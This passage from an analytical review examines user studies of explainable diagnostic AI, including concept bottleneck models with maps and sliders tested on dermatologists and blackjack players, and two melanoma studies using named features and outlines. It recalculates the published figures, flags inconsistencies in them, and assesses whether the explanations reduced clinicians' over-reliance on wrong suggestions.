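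With maps, the left side is 47 − 49 = −2, so W = 8. Without maps, it is 46 − 45 = 1, so W = 9.5. W is a count and must be a whole number, so one of the published figures must be off by at least one answer, and the true value is probably 9 or 10. Over-reliance was therefore about 44% with maps and 50% to 56% without them.

The doctors with maps also accepted 39 of 42 correct suggestions, compared with 36 or 37 of 42 for the others. So they followed the model slightly more when it was right and slightly less when it was wrong, unlike the invented doctor in the first section, who followed it more in both cases. But each difference is only one to three answers.

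The doctors made 26 mistakes, 17 or 18 of them on the three photographs that the model got wrong. The model's errors may have misled them, or those three lesions may have been hard to diagnose. A group of doctors working without the model would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Did the doctors who left the sliders alone trust the model too much?

Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's true accuracy. On photographs where a doctor did not intervene, the doctor's diagnosis matched the model's 81.8% of the time, although the model was only 70% accurate. Where a doctor did intervene, the diagnosis matched the model's first suggestion 65.6% of the time.

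The comparison is flawed because the 70% covers all ten photographs, while the 81.8% covers only the 88 decisions in which nobody moved a slider. Doctors probably moved a slider more often when a suggestion looked doubtful. If so, the model was more accurate on the photographs they left alone, and a higher rate of agreement there would be reasonable.

The published figures allow a fairer test. Four doctors without maps used the sliders, on 27 photographs in total. Each doctor saw only three wrong suggestions, so the model was wrong on at most 12 of those 27. Three doctors with maps used the sliders, on 5 photographs in total. At most 17 of the 36 wrong suggestions were therefore among these 32 decisions, and at least 19 were among the other 88. The model was right on at most 69 of those 88, or 78%, and the doctors agreed with it on 72.

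So the doctors agreed with the model more often than it was right, even on these photographs. But the excess could be as small as three decisions. It could also be larger than the paper suggests, because the model may have been right on as few as 52 of the 88.

The claim about better-adjusted trust is weaker. The model's accuracy on the 32 photographs with interventions could have been anywhere from 47% to 100%, so the similarity between 65.6% and 70% is weak evidence. The doctors also chose when to use the sliders, so the statistically significant difference in agreement (p = 0.03) doesn't show that using them affected agreement.

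### Sliders as another way to learn about the model

The doctors with maps made 11 interventions, and those without made 82. Furby and colleagues conclude that the maps gave enough insight to make interventions less necessary. They suggest that maps can partly replace sliders, even though a map, unlike a slider, doesn't show how a concept affects the diagnosis.

Two people account for most of this difference. Together they made almost 60 of the 93 interventions, and both must have been in the group without maps. Without them, the totals would be about 23 and 11. Four of the six doctors without maps used the sliders at all, compared with three of the six with maps.

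The groups did use the sliders differently. Furby and colleagues count an intervention as an error correction if the doctor changes a concept only once and moves it close to 0 or 1, and they interpret any other change as exploration. By this definition, the doctors without maps made 48 corrections and 34 exploratory changes, while those with maps made no corrections. On each of their five photographs, the doctors with maps moved a single slider about twice and apparently put it back near its original position.

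That could be because the maps showed doctors what the others had to find out with sliders. It could also be because a map made a wrong concept score look convincing, so doctors were less likely to correct it. Three people moving sliders on five photographs is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

The corrections brought little benefit. The doctors without maps made the concept predictions more accurate, but this did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders on at least one photograph were right 55 times out of 70 (78.6%), and those who never used them were right 39 times out of 50 (78.0%).

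Results from simulated interventions look much better. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), software used the recorded concept labels to edit the predictions for photographs of birds, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits corrected 61% of the model's mistakes and made 10% of its correct answers wrong. But no person had to find the errors, either here or in the automatic corrections by Koh and colleagues. A doctor may also correct concepts that hardly affect the diagnosis.

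Furby and colleagues suspect that the model and the doctors relied on different concepts. Another reason Furby gives is that the part of the model that computes the diagnosis learned from true concept values, which are all 0 or 1 and occur in realistic combinations. Someone who sets one concept to 0.5 and leaves 21 others unchanged may produce a combination unlike any in the training data.

### What the doctors said about the explanations

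After the last photograph, the doctors rated ten statements from the System Causability Scale from 1 to 5. Judging by the averages, 11 of them answered, five with maps and six without. Those with maps rated "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" higher, at 4.20 on average against 3.33. They also agreed more strongly that they needed no support to understand the explanations (4.00 against 3.33).

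Furby and colleagues see the second of these results as a sign that maps may help people interpret concept predictions. But the group with maps rated five of the ten statements higher and the other five lower than the group without maps. For example, they agreed less that the explanations helped them understand causality (2.80 against 3.17) and that they could change the level of detail (2.60 against 3.67). The overall scores were 0.67 with maps and 0.68 without. Citing only the statements with the largest gains would be misleading, especially because one doctor's rating can shift a five-person average by almost a point.

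The written comments don't suggest that the maps helped either, as no doctor mentioned them or the sliders. A third of the doctors questioned what the concepts meant or whether they were useful. One was unsure what the survey meant by "explanations" and so marked most statements as neutral. Another thought the AI might help students or doctors outside dermatology. At the start of the study, the doctors said that the AI had not influenced most of their answers, though they said this a little less often later on.

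### Blackjack with a good or a bad adviser

The second study had more participants and a task that needed no medical training. In blackjack, a player tries to get closer to 21 points than the dealer without going over. Participants played for a score, without betting, and could take another card ("hit"), stop ("stand") or give up the hand for a smaller loss ("surrender"). Furby and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect accuracy.

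The model scored 28 concepts from a picture of the cards, then used the scores to suggest a move. The concepts include the total of the player's hand, the dealer's first card and whether an ace can count as 11. *Dataset Card for Blackjack* lists them all.

Half of the players had an accurate model, which got 98.9% of the moves right in a test. The researchers deliberately impaired the other half's model by training it on pictures in which aces and sevens came from a deck with a different design, so it often misread those cards in the game. It suggested the right move in 81.3% of test pictures. It got 96.4% of its concept predictions right, or about one wrong per picture, since it predicted 28 concepts for each.

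For each model, there were four groups of 13 players:

1. The suggested move only.
2. The suggested move and three concepts.
3. The suggested move, all concepts and a slider for each.
4. The same as group 3, plus a map for each concept.

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the maps. Players in group 3 had the sliders and many more concepts than players in group 2, so comparing those two groups can't separate the effects of the two changes. Everyone played one game without the model and then 14 with it.

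The table shows the average share of correct moves. The last two rows each have two figures because the paper doesn't give an average for the whole group. The first is for players who never used the sliders, and the second is for those who did.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Plus three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Plus all concepts and sliders | 86.6% / 83.8% | 75.7% / 84.3% |
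| Plus a map for each concept | 83.4% / 83.4% | 83.5% / 86.6% |

Players who saw three concepts, without sliders or maps, did best with the accurate model. Across both models, they were also more accurate than players who saw only the suggested move (one-tailed p = 0.042). This is the only statistically significant gain in accuracy from an explanation in either study. A short list may have been easier to use than a long one. In the scene experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people recognised fewer of the concepts when they had more to check.

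Maps did not improve players' scores when the model was accurate. Players with maps scored 83.4%, while those with sliders but no maps averaged between 83.8% and 86.6%, the figures for the two parts of that group.

With the inaccurate model, the map group probably did better. Its average was between 83.5% and 86.6%, compared with 75.7% to 84.3% without maps. Most of the apparent gain comes from players who never used a slider. Among them, the difference was 7.8 points with a standard error of about 5.4, so chance could easily explain it. Furby and colleagues report no significance test for the effect of maps in this study.

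The players' comments don't suggest that maps helped them see what was wrong with the inaccurate model, although such a benefit would make sense. A map might show, for instance, that the model had overlooked an ace when it added up the hand. Seven of the 13 players who had sliders but no maps described part of what was wrong with the model, compared with five of the 13 who had both and two of 13 in each of the groups without sliders. One player who saw only the suggested moves still noticed that the AI always seemed to count an ace as 1.

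Nobody in the map groups commented on the maps, and Furby concludes that players may have overlooked them. A map also adds little in blackjack. The dealer's cards are at the top of the picture and the player's are at the bottom, so players already know where to look for a concept such as "the dealer's first card is a 10". In a skin lesion, a named feature could be almost anywhere.

The survey of card players did not replicate the doctors' result. Players with maps agreed slightly less that they had understood the explanations. Their rating was 4.08 for both models, while players without maps gave 4.23 for the accurate model and 4.17 for the inaccurate one. For each model, the overall scores were the same with and without maps.

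### Errors in the published figures

Some of the published figures for the card game are wrong, and a few of the errors affect the conclusions.

In one passage, the paper gives the models' task accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%. According to the thesis, these are the concept accuracies, and the correct task accuracies are 98.9% and 81.3%. The difference matters most for the inaccurate model, with which players agreed 74.6% of the time. That is only slightly less often than the model was right if its accuracy was 81.3%, whereas an accuracy of 96.4% would suggest that players strongly distrusted a good model. Players also had their own habits, such as rarely surrendering even when the guide recommended it, perhaps because they had no money at stake.

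The table of players' accuracy gives 84.6% for all players with the accurate model and 78.1% for all players with the inaccurate one, the same figures it gives for those who saw only the suggested move. At least one of these overall figures must be wrong, because half the players had each model and the two figures average 81.4%, but the table gives 83.6% for everyone. The subgroup figures imply about 86% and 81% instead.

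The same table says that players who used the sliders were right 83.3% of the time and those who didn't 84.7%. These two values appear to be swapped. There were 23 slider users and 81 others, and only the reverse assignment produces the overall average:

(23 × 84.7 + 81 × 83.3) / 104 = 83.6

The thesis's breakdown by type of move also suggests that the two groups were switched. It lists some correct surrenders for the group labelled as slider users, although none of the subgroups that used sliders had any. With the groups swapped, slider users were slightly more accurate than the rest, which matches the trend described in the paper's text, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

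The thesis also splits the players by skill and reports accuracies of 89% or more for nine of the ten subgroups. Those figures are inconsistent with an overall average of 83.6%, and the thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy. None of these errors directly affects the rows for the map groups, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of a few percentage points.

### More agreement without more trust

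The card players' results also weaken the claim that maps reduce the need for interventions. Players with maps made fewer interventions than those without when the model was accurate (29 against 55), but more when it was inaccurate (86 against 73). When players with maps used the sliders, they also moved them more often per turn, about 4.5 to 4.8 times compared with 3.5 to 3.9 for players without maps. A map may prompt a player to investigate a suspicious score instead of resolving their doubt about it. As with the doctors, a few active people could have produced these differences, since only 23 of the 52 players with sliders ever used them.

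Interventions seemed to increase agreement. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they used the sliders and on 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues interpret this as higher trust. With the accurate model, they consider it over-trust, because the extra agreement did not improve accuracy.

The agreement measure casts doubt on both readings. The model may suggest a different move after an intervention, and the main measure counts a match with any suggestion shown. Players used sliders on 60 moves and chose the model's first suggestion on 46 of them (76.7%), almost the same rate as on moves without interventions. Counting later suggestions as well raised the total to 52.

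A player who wants to stand can keep moving sliders until the model's suggestion is "stand". The player's choice then matches the suggestion only because the player changed the model's input, so the match is poor evidence of trust. Furby expected people to keep moving the sliders until they agreed with the model.

The problem is worse in the skin study, which had only two possible diagnoses. If an intervention changed the model's suggestion, both diagnoses had appeared on the screen, so either choice counted as agreement. The paper reports that agreement on photographs with interventions rose by almost 13 percentage points, from 21 to 25 of 32. But the doctors' choices matched the model's final diagnosis in only 21 cases, the same number that matched its first.

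When players used the sliders to correct the inaccurate model, they clearly improved its concept predictions, and over the first few changes its suggested moves stayed as good or got better. The accurate model had little to correct, and players' changes mostly made both its concept predictions and its suggested moves worse. Players could add up the cards to see whether the model had miscounted a hand, but the doctors' task was harder because whether a lesion counts as a "plaque" is a matter of judgement.

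### A larger test of sliders

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of concepts and sliders with far more people, but without maps. The researchers analysed answers from 705 participants, who judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. They randomly assigned people to work alone, with only the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts they could also change. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

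On the emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's label were right 81% of the time, and those who also saw concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them. The three groups with help from the model did not differ significantly overall. But a fixed list of concepts, without sliders or maps, reduced over-reliance on the model. On emails that the model misjudged, people who saw this list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

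Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues found that concept models did better than the label alone only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls. This may help explain the weak results for sliders among the doctors. They were experts judging two conditions that look clearly different, some doubted what the concepts meant, and five of the twelve never moved a slider.

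## Do named and marked skin features help dermatologists diagnose melanoma?

Two studies led from the German Cancer Research Center tested concepts and maps on many more skin specialists than the twelve in Wales. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues gave 116 clinicians their system, which names features and outlines regions. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but not measurably more accurate. The group then repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and a revised system, and accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points.

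### Teaching a network where to look

The system's vocabulary contains ten features that suggest melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and eight that suggest a nevus, such as a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists used it to annotate 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They knew the diagnosis, picked the features that explained it and drew a region for each. Each lesion was annotated by at least two of them, and its final label included every feature that any of them picked. The network learned from 2,646 of these images.

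The annotators' regions played a direct part in the training. Ordinary concept bottleneck models learn only whether a concept is present, but this one minimised a sum of two penalties:

L = L_C + 10 × L_A

L_C is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong features. L_A is a penalty for maps in the wrong place:

L_A = 1 − average over features of 2AH / (A + H)

A is the Grad-CAM map for a feature, and H is the region the dermatologists drew. If the map and the region each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the fraction is 2 × 50 / 200 = 0.5, and the penalty is also 0.5. A perfect match would reduce the penalty to 0.

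After this training, the system's maps for new images overlapped with regions drawn by doctors by 0.48 on the same scale, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary network trained without annotations. The average map value was 36 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4 times for the ordinary network. This suggests the system relies less on rulers and pen marks, which usually lie outside the lesion. But the overlap score pools all the regions in an image, so it can't show whether the outline labelled "grey patterns" falls on something grey. The extra training didn't make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for the ordinary network.

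The system agreed with doctors on features about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. Chanda and colleagues compared the system's and doctors' lists for each image with the same kind of score, which would give 0.5 to two lists of two features with one in common. The average was 0.27, compared with 0.28 for pairs of doctors who looked at the same lesion. Describing the system's choices as strongly aligned with the doctors', as Chanda and colleagues do, is therefore generous. With agreement this low, a dermatologist who sees the label "grey patterns" may disagree with it even when the system has been trained well.

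Many of the doctors in the study rejected the system's most common explanation for a nevus, "melanoma simulator", which is a label for nevi that look like melanomas. One annotator had chosen this label for most of the nevus images. An outline also seems to add little to it, because resembling a melanoma is a property of the whole lesion. The same is true of "only one pattern and only one colour". Unlike most of the melanoma features, several of the nevus features have no specific place in the lesion that an outline can mark.

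### From heatmap to outline

The first design for the display was a rainbow-coloured heatmap. Two dermatologists who advised on the project objected that it covered the lesion, so they had to switch between the map and the plain photograph. The researchers replaced it with white polygons. They also tried darkening everything outside the polygons, but the dermatologists wanted to judge those areas as well.

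The software draws each polygon around the highest values in a feature's Grad-CAM map. The paper describes the cut-off as the top 20% of values in one passage and as values of 0.7 or higher in another. These rules can give quite different pictures. If a map has one sharp peak over a cluster of black dots, a cut-off of 0.7 would mark only the peak, whereas the top 20% of pixels would fill a fifth of the photograph, however small the cluster is.

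The outlines are also coarser than they look. The network, a ResNet50, reduces a 224×224-pixel photograph to a 7×7 grid before Grad-CAM computes the map, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Many of the dots and lines that dermatologists look for are smaller than that. Chanda and colleagues consider their version unsuitable for clinics. They imagine a tool that lets doctors switch between heatmap and outline and set the threshold.

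The researchers ran their scrambling test of faithfulness on 200 images for each threshold in a series from 5 to 95, compared the result with the ordinary network's, and concluded that the system's explanations are faithful. But the test is weak evidence that the system used the marked pixels for the reason given in the label, because scrambling the middle of a melanoma destroys its colour, lines and dots at once.

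### Three rounds with the same lesions

The study ran from July to December 2022. Each doctor judged 15 images, made up of seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat, in three rounds:

1. Without AI. The doctors gave a diagnosis, picked features from the list and drew the regions themselves.
2. With the system's diagnosis only.
3. With the diagnosis, the named features and the outlines. The screen also said whether the system had "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" for a feature.

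At least two weeks passed between rounds, and the researchers did not tell participants that the lesions were the same. Of the 116 people who completed the last round, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a nurse consultant. Seven came from a pilot study and had not judged these lesions without AI, so the comparison with the first round covers 109 people.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | With features and outlines |
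|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the diagnosis alone raised doctors' accuracy by 6 points, and 77 of the 109 doctors improved. Adding the explanations raised it by less than one more point, a difference that chance alone would produce about a third of the time (p = 0.34). With the explanations, 52 doctors did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

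Doctors could answer "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)", and the researchers counted both nevus answers as "nevus". Choosing "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma therefore counted as an error, even though the melanoma would have been removed. The study doesn't report whether explanations changed how many melanomas the doctors would have left in place.

### Where the extra agreement went

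Agreement with the system rose by a statistically significant 2.4 points (p = 0.009). The formulas from the first section show why this improved accuracy so little, even though the system was right far more often than the doctors were on their own.

Assume that the system was wrong on 19% of the images, which follows from its balanced accuracy of 81% on a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and nevi. Of 100 lesions, it then judged 81 correctly and 19 incorrectly. The doctors' agreement figures give the rest:

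| Per 100 lesions | Diagnosis only | With features and outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 63.0% of 19 = 12.0 | 67.9% of 19 = 12.9 |
| Right suggestions accepted | 77.1 − 12.0 = 65.1 | 79.5 − 12.9 = 66.6 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 19 − 12.0 = 7.0 | 19 − 12.9 = 6.1 |
| Correct diagnoses (rows 2 and 3, before rounding) | 72.2 | 72.7 |

The results are close to the published accuracies of 72.3% and 73.2%, so the assumption fits. Of the 2.4 extra agreements, about 1.5 were with correct suggestions, each adding a correct diagnosis, and about 0.9 were with wrong suggestions, each removing one. The net gain is about half a correct diagnosis per 100 lesions.

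If e is the system's error rate, the change in accuracy is

Δaccuracy = Δagreement − 2e × Δover-reliance

With a 4.9-point rise in over-reliance, the gain would disappear for a system that is wrong a quarter of the time. If the system were wrong only 10% of the time and doctors reacted the same way, accuracy would rise by 1.4 points. Newer models have not clearly reached a 10% error rate outside test collections. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for AI on a two-way classification of real-world cases, almost the same as for this system.

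The rise in over-reliance is uncertain. Each doctor saw only about three wrong suggestions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9 (p = 0.126). Doctors working alone also misjudged a third of the lesions, so some of those who agreed with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it.

Still, these figures are no evidence that the explanations helped doctors tell right suggestions from wrong ones. When doctors saw only the diagnosis, they accepted about 80% of the right suggestions and 63% of the wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. When they also saw the features and outlines, they accepted 82% and 68%, a gap of 14 points.

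In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data along with nine other datasets of human decisions and also found that the explained advice did no better than the plain advice. They think AI advice in general is weak because people can't tell well enough when it is wrong. They simulated a different procedure, in which a doctor and the system judge a lesion separately and, if they disagree, a second doctor decides. On the melanoma images, this beat plain advice by about 3 points, a larger gain than the explanations had produced, but it required a second doctor for a third of the lesions.

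### Twelve per cent more confidence, or a quarter of a point

The main results of the 2024 study concern how the doctors felt. With explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.25% and their trust in the system's suggestions rose by 17.52% (p < 0.0001 for both).

These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the doctors' average confidence rose from about 7.52 to 7.78 and their average trust from about 6.72 to 6.95, each an increase of roughly a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. These overall averages come from combining the averages that Chanda and colleagues report for two groups of images.

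The gap probably arises because the researchers calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged those percentages. Suppose a doctor rates her confidence in one lesion at 4 and later at 8, and in another at 8 and later at 4. The changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, although her mean rating is 6 both times. Random variation between rounds can therefore look like a rise in confidence. The significance tests also treated the 1,714 ratings as independent, although each doctor supplied about 15.

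The quarter-point increase in the doctors' confidence may still be real. It would be welcome for correct diagnoses but worrying for mistaken ones, and the paper doesn't report confidence separately for the two.

The notes on how sure the system was had little influence on doctors' trust or confidence. In the third round, doctors rated their trust at 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and at 6.96 when it did not. Their own confidence was slightly higher with strong evidence (7.82 against 7.69), but there was already a similar difference of 0.07 points in the second round, before they saw the notes.

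For lesions that both they and the system classified as melanoma, doctors trusted the system somewhat more when it named the features they had picked in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1), which Chanda and colleagues attribute to the unpopular "melanoma simulator". The drawback of such trust is that a doctor who misreads a lesion will trust the system most when it makes the same mistake.

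### Who gained and who lost

Doctors with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, seemed to gain more from the explanations (the correlation between experience and change in accuracy was 0.2, p = 0.03). Accuracy rose most among doctors who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy. It fell most among those who rarely used dermoscopy, who had been the most accurate group when they saw the diagnosis without explanations.

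A plausible explanation for this pattern is that doctors who know these dermatological terms well can check whether the features fit the lesion. For doctors who seldom use them, the terms may distract from a suggestion that is usually right. Doctors overall scored 73% with the system, which scored 81% on its own, so they would often have done better by simply accepting its diagnosis.

But the group that scores highest in one round is also the most likely to score lower in the next, because of regression to the mean. The result also did not recur in the second study, where the correlation was −0.08. The researchers point out that they had measured experience differently, by years in the profession rather than by how often a doctor used dermoscopy.

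### Seventy-six dermatologists and an eye tracker

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had each dermatologist diagnose 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the system's diagnosis and at least two weeks later with the explanation as well. They left out the ratings and the round without AI. Most dermatologists took part online, and a webcam recorded their eye movements. Another 25 came in person and wore a dedicated eye tracker.

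The researchers had also changed the system. The 2024 version inferred "melanoma" from the features by a fixed rule, so the features on the screen were the reason for the diagnosis. The new version has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the researchers could train the diagnosis on additional images without annotations. Balanced accuracy rose to 86.5%, although it was only 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data. But the diagnosis no longer depends on the listed features, so the new version isn't a concept bottleneck model by the definition used here. In an example from the preprint (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), the screen still reads "The AI predicted Melanoma because of", followed by a feature.

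Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Each doctor diagnosed 16 lesions, so this is about one more correct diagnosis for every two doctors. The average gain was 29% of the standard deviation of the individual changes (d = 0.29). Individual doctors' accuracy commonly rose or fell by about ten points, or one or two lesions. 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 points online (p = 0.018) and 2.3 points on site (p = 0.31), where the group was too small for a difference of this size to be significant.

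The paper gives two totals for the number of participants, 75 and 76. According to the methods section, 53 people completed the first online round and three of them missed the deadline for the second, which leaves 50 online participants and, with the 25 on site, 75 in total. The results section counts 51 online participants and 76 in total. The paper doesn't explain the extra person, who may have been one of the three who missed the deadline. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because one doctor can't shift an average over 76 by much.

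The gaze data cover fewer people. They include 753 diagnoses per round, 400 of them from the 25 doctors on site. The other 353 equal about 22 complete sets of 16, so they come from fewer than half of the online participants.

### What the eyes did

Chanda and colleagues wanted to learn how dermatologists divide their attention between the explanations and the rest of the screen. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, but didn't report how many fell on the text, on the outlined regions or elsewhere. The gaze results therefore can't show whether the doctors used the outlines.

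The doctors probably either skimmed the explanatory sentences for a familiar term or read them and looked at the lesion for less time than before, judging by the fixation totals. On site, where the measurements were more precise, the average number of fixations per image rose from about 20 to 23 when the explanation appeared. The average fixation lasted 0.3 seconds, so the doctors spent about one second more on each image, for a total of about seven seconds. The example sentence in the preprint has 22 words, which most people would need about five seconds to read.

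The clearest finding is that doctors looked longer when they disagreed with the system. They made 14.2 fixations when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed if shown only the diagnosis, and 16.7 and 22.7 if also shown explanations. The researchers suggest that doctors examine a case more deeply when the system contradicts them, but a difficult lesion could also cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations. The difference was about as large without explanations, so it is weak evidence about their effect. When the system was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explaining a wrong diagnosis made doctors examine the lesion more closely.

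When doctors saw explanations, they made slightly more fixations on difficult lesions in both the online and the on-site group (a weak correlation of 0.13 in each). This pattern is missing when the two groups are combined. In the combined data, the correlation was 0.01 with explanations and 0.14 with only the diagnosis, an apparent effect of the explanations that disappears when the groups are analyzed separately.

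### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies' results are compatible, although only the eye-tracking study reports a significant gain. The gain was 0.9 points in the 2024 study (95% confidence interval about −1.0 to 2.8) and 2.8 points in the eye-tracking study (about 0.6 to 5.0), with both intervals estimated from the published p-values. Two studies of the same true effect would differ by this much or more about one time in five. Among doctors whose score changed, similar shares improved, 60% in the 2024 study and 63% in the eye-tracking study.

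If both studies measured the same effect, the best single estimate is a gain of about 1.7 points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 60 lesions. This estimate treats the studies as independent, but they are not quite, because both come from the same group and probably share many participants. Both papers offered doctors credit as collaborators for taking part, and many of the credited doctors are named in both.

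Chanda and colleagues offer three reasons why the second study may have found more. The doctors had only one task, with no ratings to fill in, the system was more accurate, and the screen showed only the feature with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier version showed all of them, including doubtful ones. A single feature is quicker to check and more likely to be right, but the two displays may have differed less than this third reason suggests. According to the 2024 methods section, doctors saw explanations only for features that scored above 0.7, or for the best one if none did.

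A more accurate system doesn't by itself explain a larger gain from explanations, since the doctors had its diagnosis in both rounds. But it does make each additional agreement more likely to be correct. In the on-site group's 400 diagnoses, the number of agreements with the system rose by 13, from 342 to 355, and the number of correct answers rose by about 9. There were two possible answers, so if the system made the same predictions in both rounds, which the paper implies but doesn't state, the doctors accepted 11 more right suggestions and 2 more wrong ones. Right suggestions thus made up 85% of the extra agreement, about the same as the system's overall accuracy. Doctors who had merely become more willing to accept its suggestions, right or wrong, would have produced the same result.

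In both studies, all the doctors saw the bare diagnosis first and the explanation later, on the same lesions, so any benefit from a second or third look would count as a benefit of the explanation. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology studies to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, so few probably recognised a particular mole after three weeks. But the doctors could have improved with practice even without recognising the moles. In the 2024 study, they had already spent the first round choosing features from the same list and drawing regions on the same lesions, and in both studies they had time to get used to the system. Fatigue or boredom could also have made their later results worse. If half of the doctors had started with the explanations, the researchers could have measured these effects and removed them.

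The lesions also differed from those doctors usually see. All of them had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and half were melanomas. In a clinic, most lesions are clearly benign, and the doctor knows the patient's age and history.

### The name, the outline or both?

Even if none of these objections applied, a gain would not show that the outlines helped, because dermatologists always saw them with the feature names and, in 2024, also with the notes on the strength of the evidence.

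Some later accounts overlook this. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), a paper on software that outlines skin lesions, says that a study with 76 dermatologists showed that heatmaps led to more accurate diagnoses. The number suggests that this is the eye-tracking study. If so, the paper is wrong to credit heatmaps alone, because the doctors saw outlines instead, together with text. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), a review partly written by members of the same German group, credits the rise in confidence in the first study to the list of features and doesn't mention the outlines. Either paper could be right about what helped the doctors, but the results of the two studies can't show which is.

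Few experiments can show whether named and marked skin features help dermatologists diagnose melanoma. Allen and colleagues found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, and only eight examined how people deal with the explanations. The study of twelve specialists in Wales added maps to a fixed list of concepts, but with six doctors per group it was too small to settle the question. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that writes a short report about a lesion's asymmetry, border and colour. Three dermatologists rated its interpretability at 4.60 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show whether the reports improve diagnoses.

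In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students chest X-rays with an AI suggestion and either a saliency map, a written explanation, both or neither, with the four conditions in random order. The melanoma studies lack this design. In the X-ray study, text and map had different effects on how readily people followed wrong advice, so if a study always shows them together, the two effects can partly cancel out and be missed.

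The largest recent experiment on skin images, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), also compared kinds of explanation. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, explanations in this field include heat maps and texts written by a language model, and the lay people's gains came largely from deferring to the AI. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author says that the texts gave lay people their largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%.

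These results apply only partly to dermatologists. The physicians were not skin specialists, and the explanations were fluent paragraphs from a language model, not feature names that a doctor can look for in the lesion. Xu and colleagues also report that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. This is relevant to both melanoma studies, because in the rounds with AI the dermatologists always saw its diagnosis together with the image and could not form their own opinion first.

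## When do maps make people trust a wrong prediction?

People accept wrong predictions from AI even without a map, as doctors in the first melanoma study often did when they saw only the system's diagnosis. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, counts ten studies out of 57 that describe over-reliance or a related bias. A map adds to the harm if it leads people to accept an error they would otherwise have rejected, or makes them surer of it. This could happen in three ways:

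1. The map marks a sensible place, but the model used something else there. A map for "grey patterns" covers the middle of the lesion, which is partly grey, but the score came from the texture of the skin.
2. The concept is absent, but its map looks reasonable. A map for "black dots at the edge" lights up part of the edge, and the doctor finds a speck there that could pass for a dot.
3. The doctor doesn't check the map at all. Having an explanation on the screen is enough to make the system seem reliable.

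Most experiments on this question used label maps, and one used drawn boxes, so their results apply to concept predictions only in part.

### Eyebrows and the wrong syndrome

A map that marked a sensible place may have misled specialists in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Thirty-one medical geneticists diagnosed 18 children from their faces, three with each of five genetic syndromes and three unaffected. They rated their confidence in each diagnosis, then saw the software's output and answered again. Eighteen geneticists, chosen at random, saw only the software's probabilities. The other 13 also saw a label map and a relevance score for each of three regions (eyes, nose and mouth). The researchers chose the faces so that the software was right on 12 and wrong on six.

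The table shows how the answers changed after the geneticists saw the output. Confidence is on a five-step scale.

| | Probabilities only | Plus maps and region scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all faces | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy, software right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, software wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, software right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
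| Confidence, software wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

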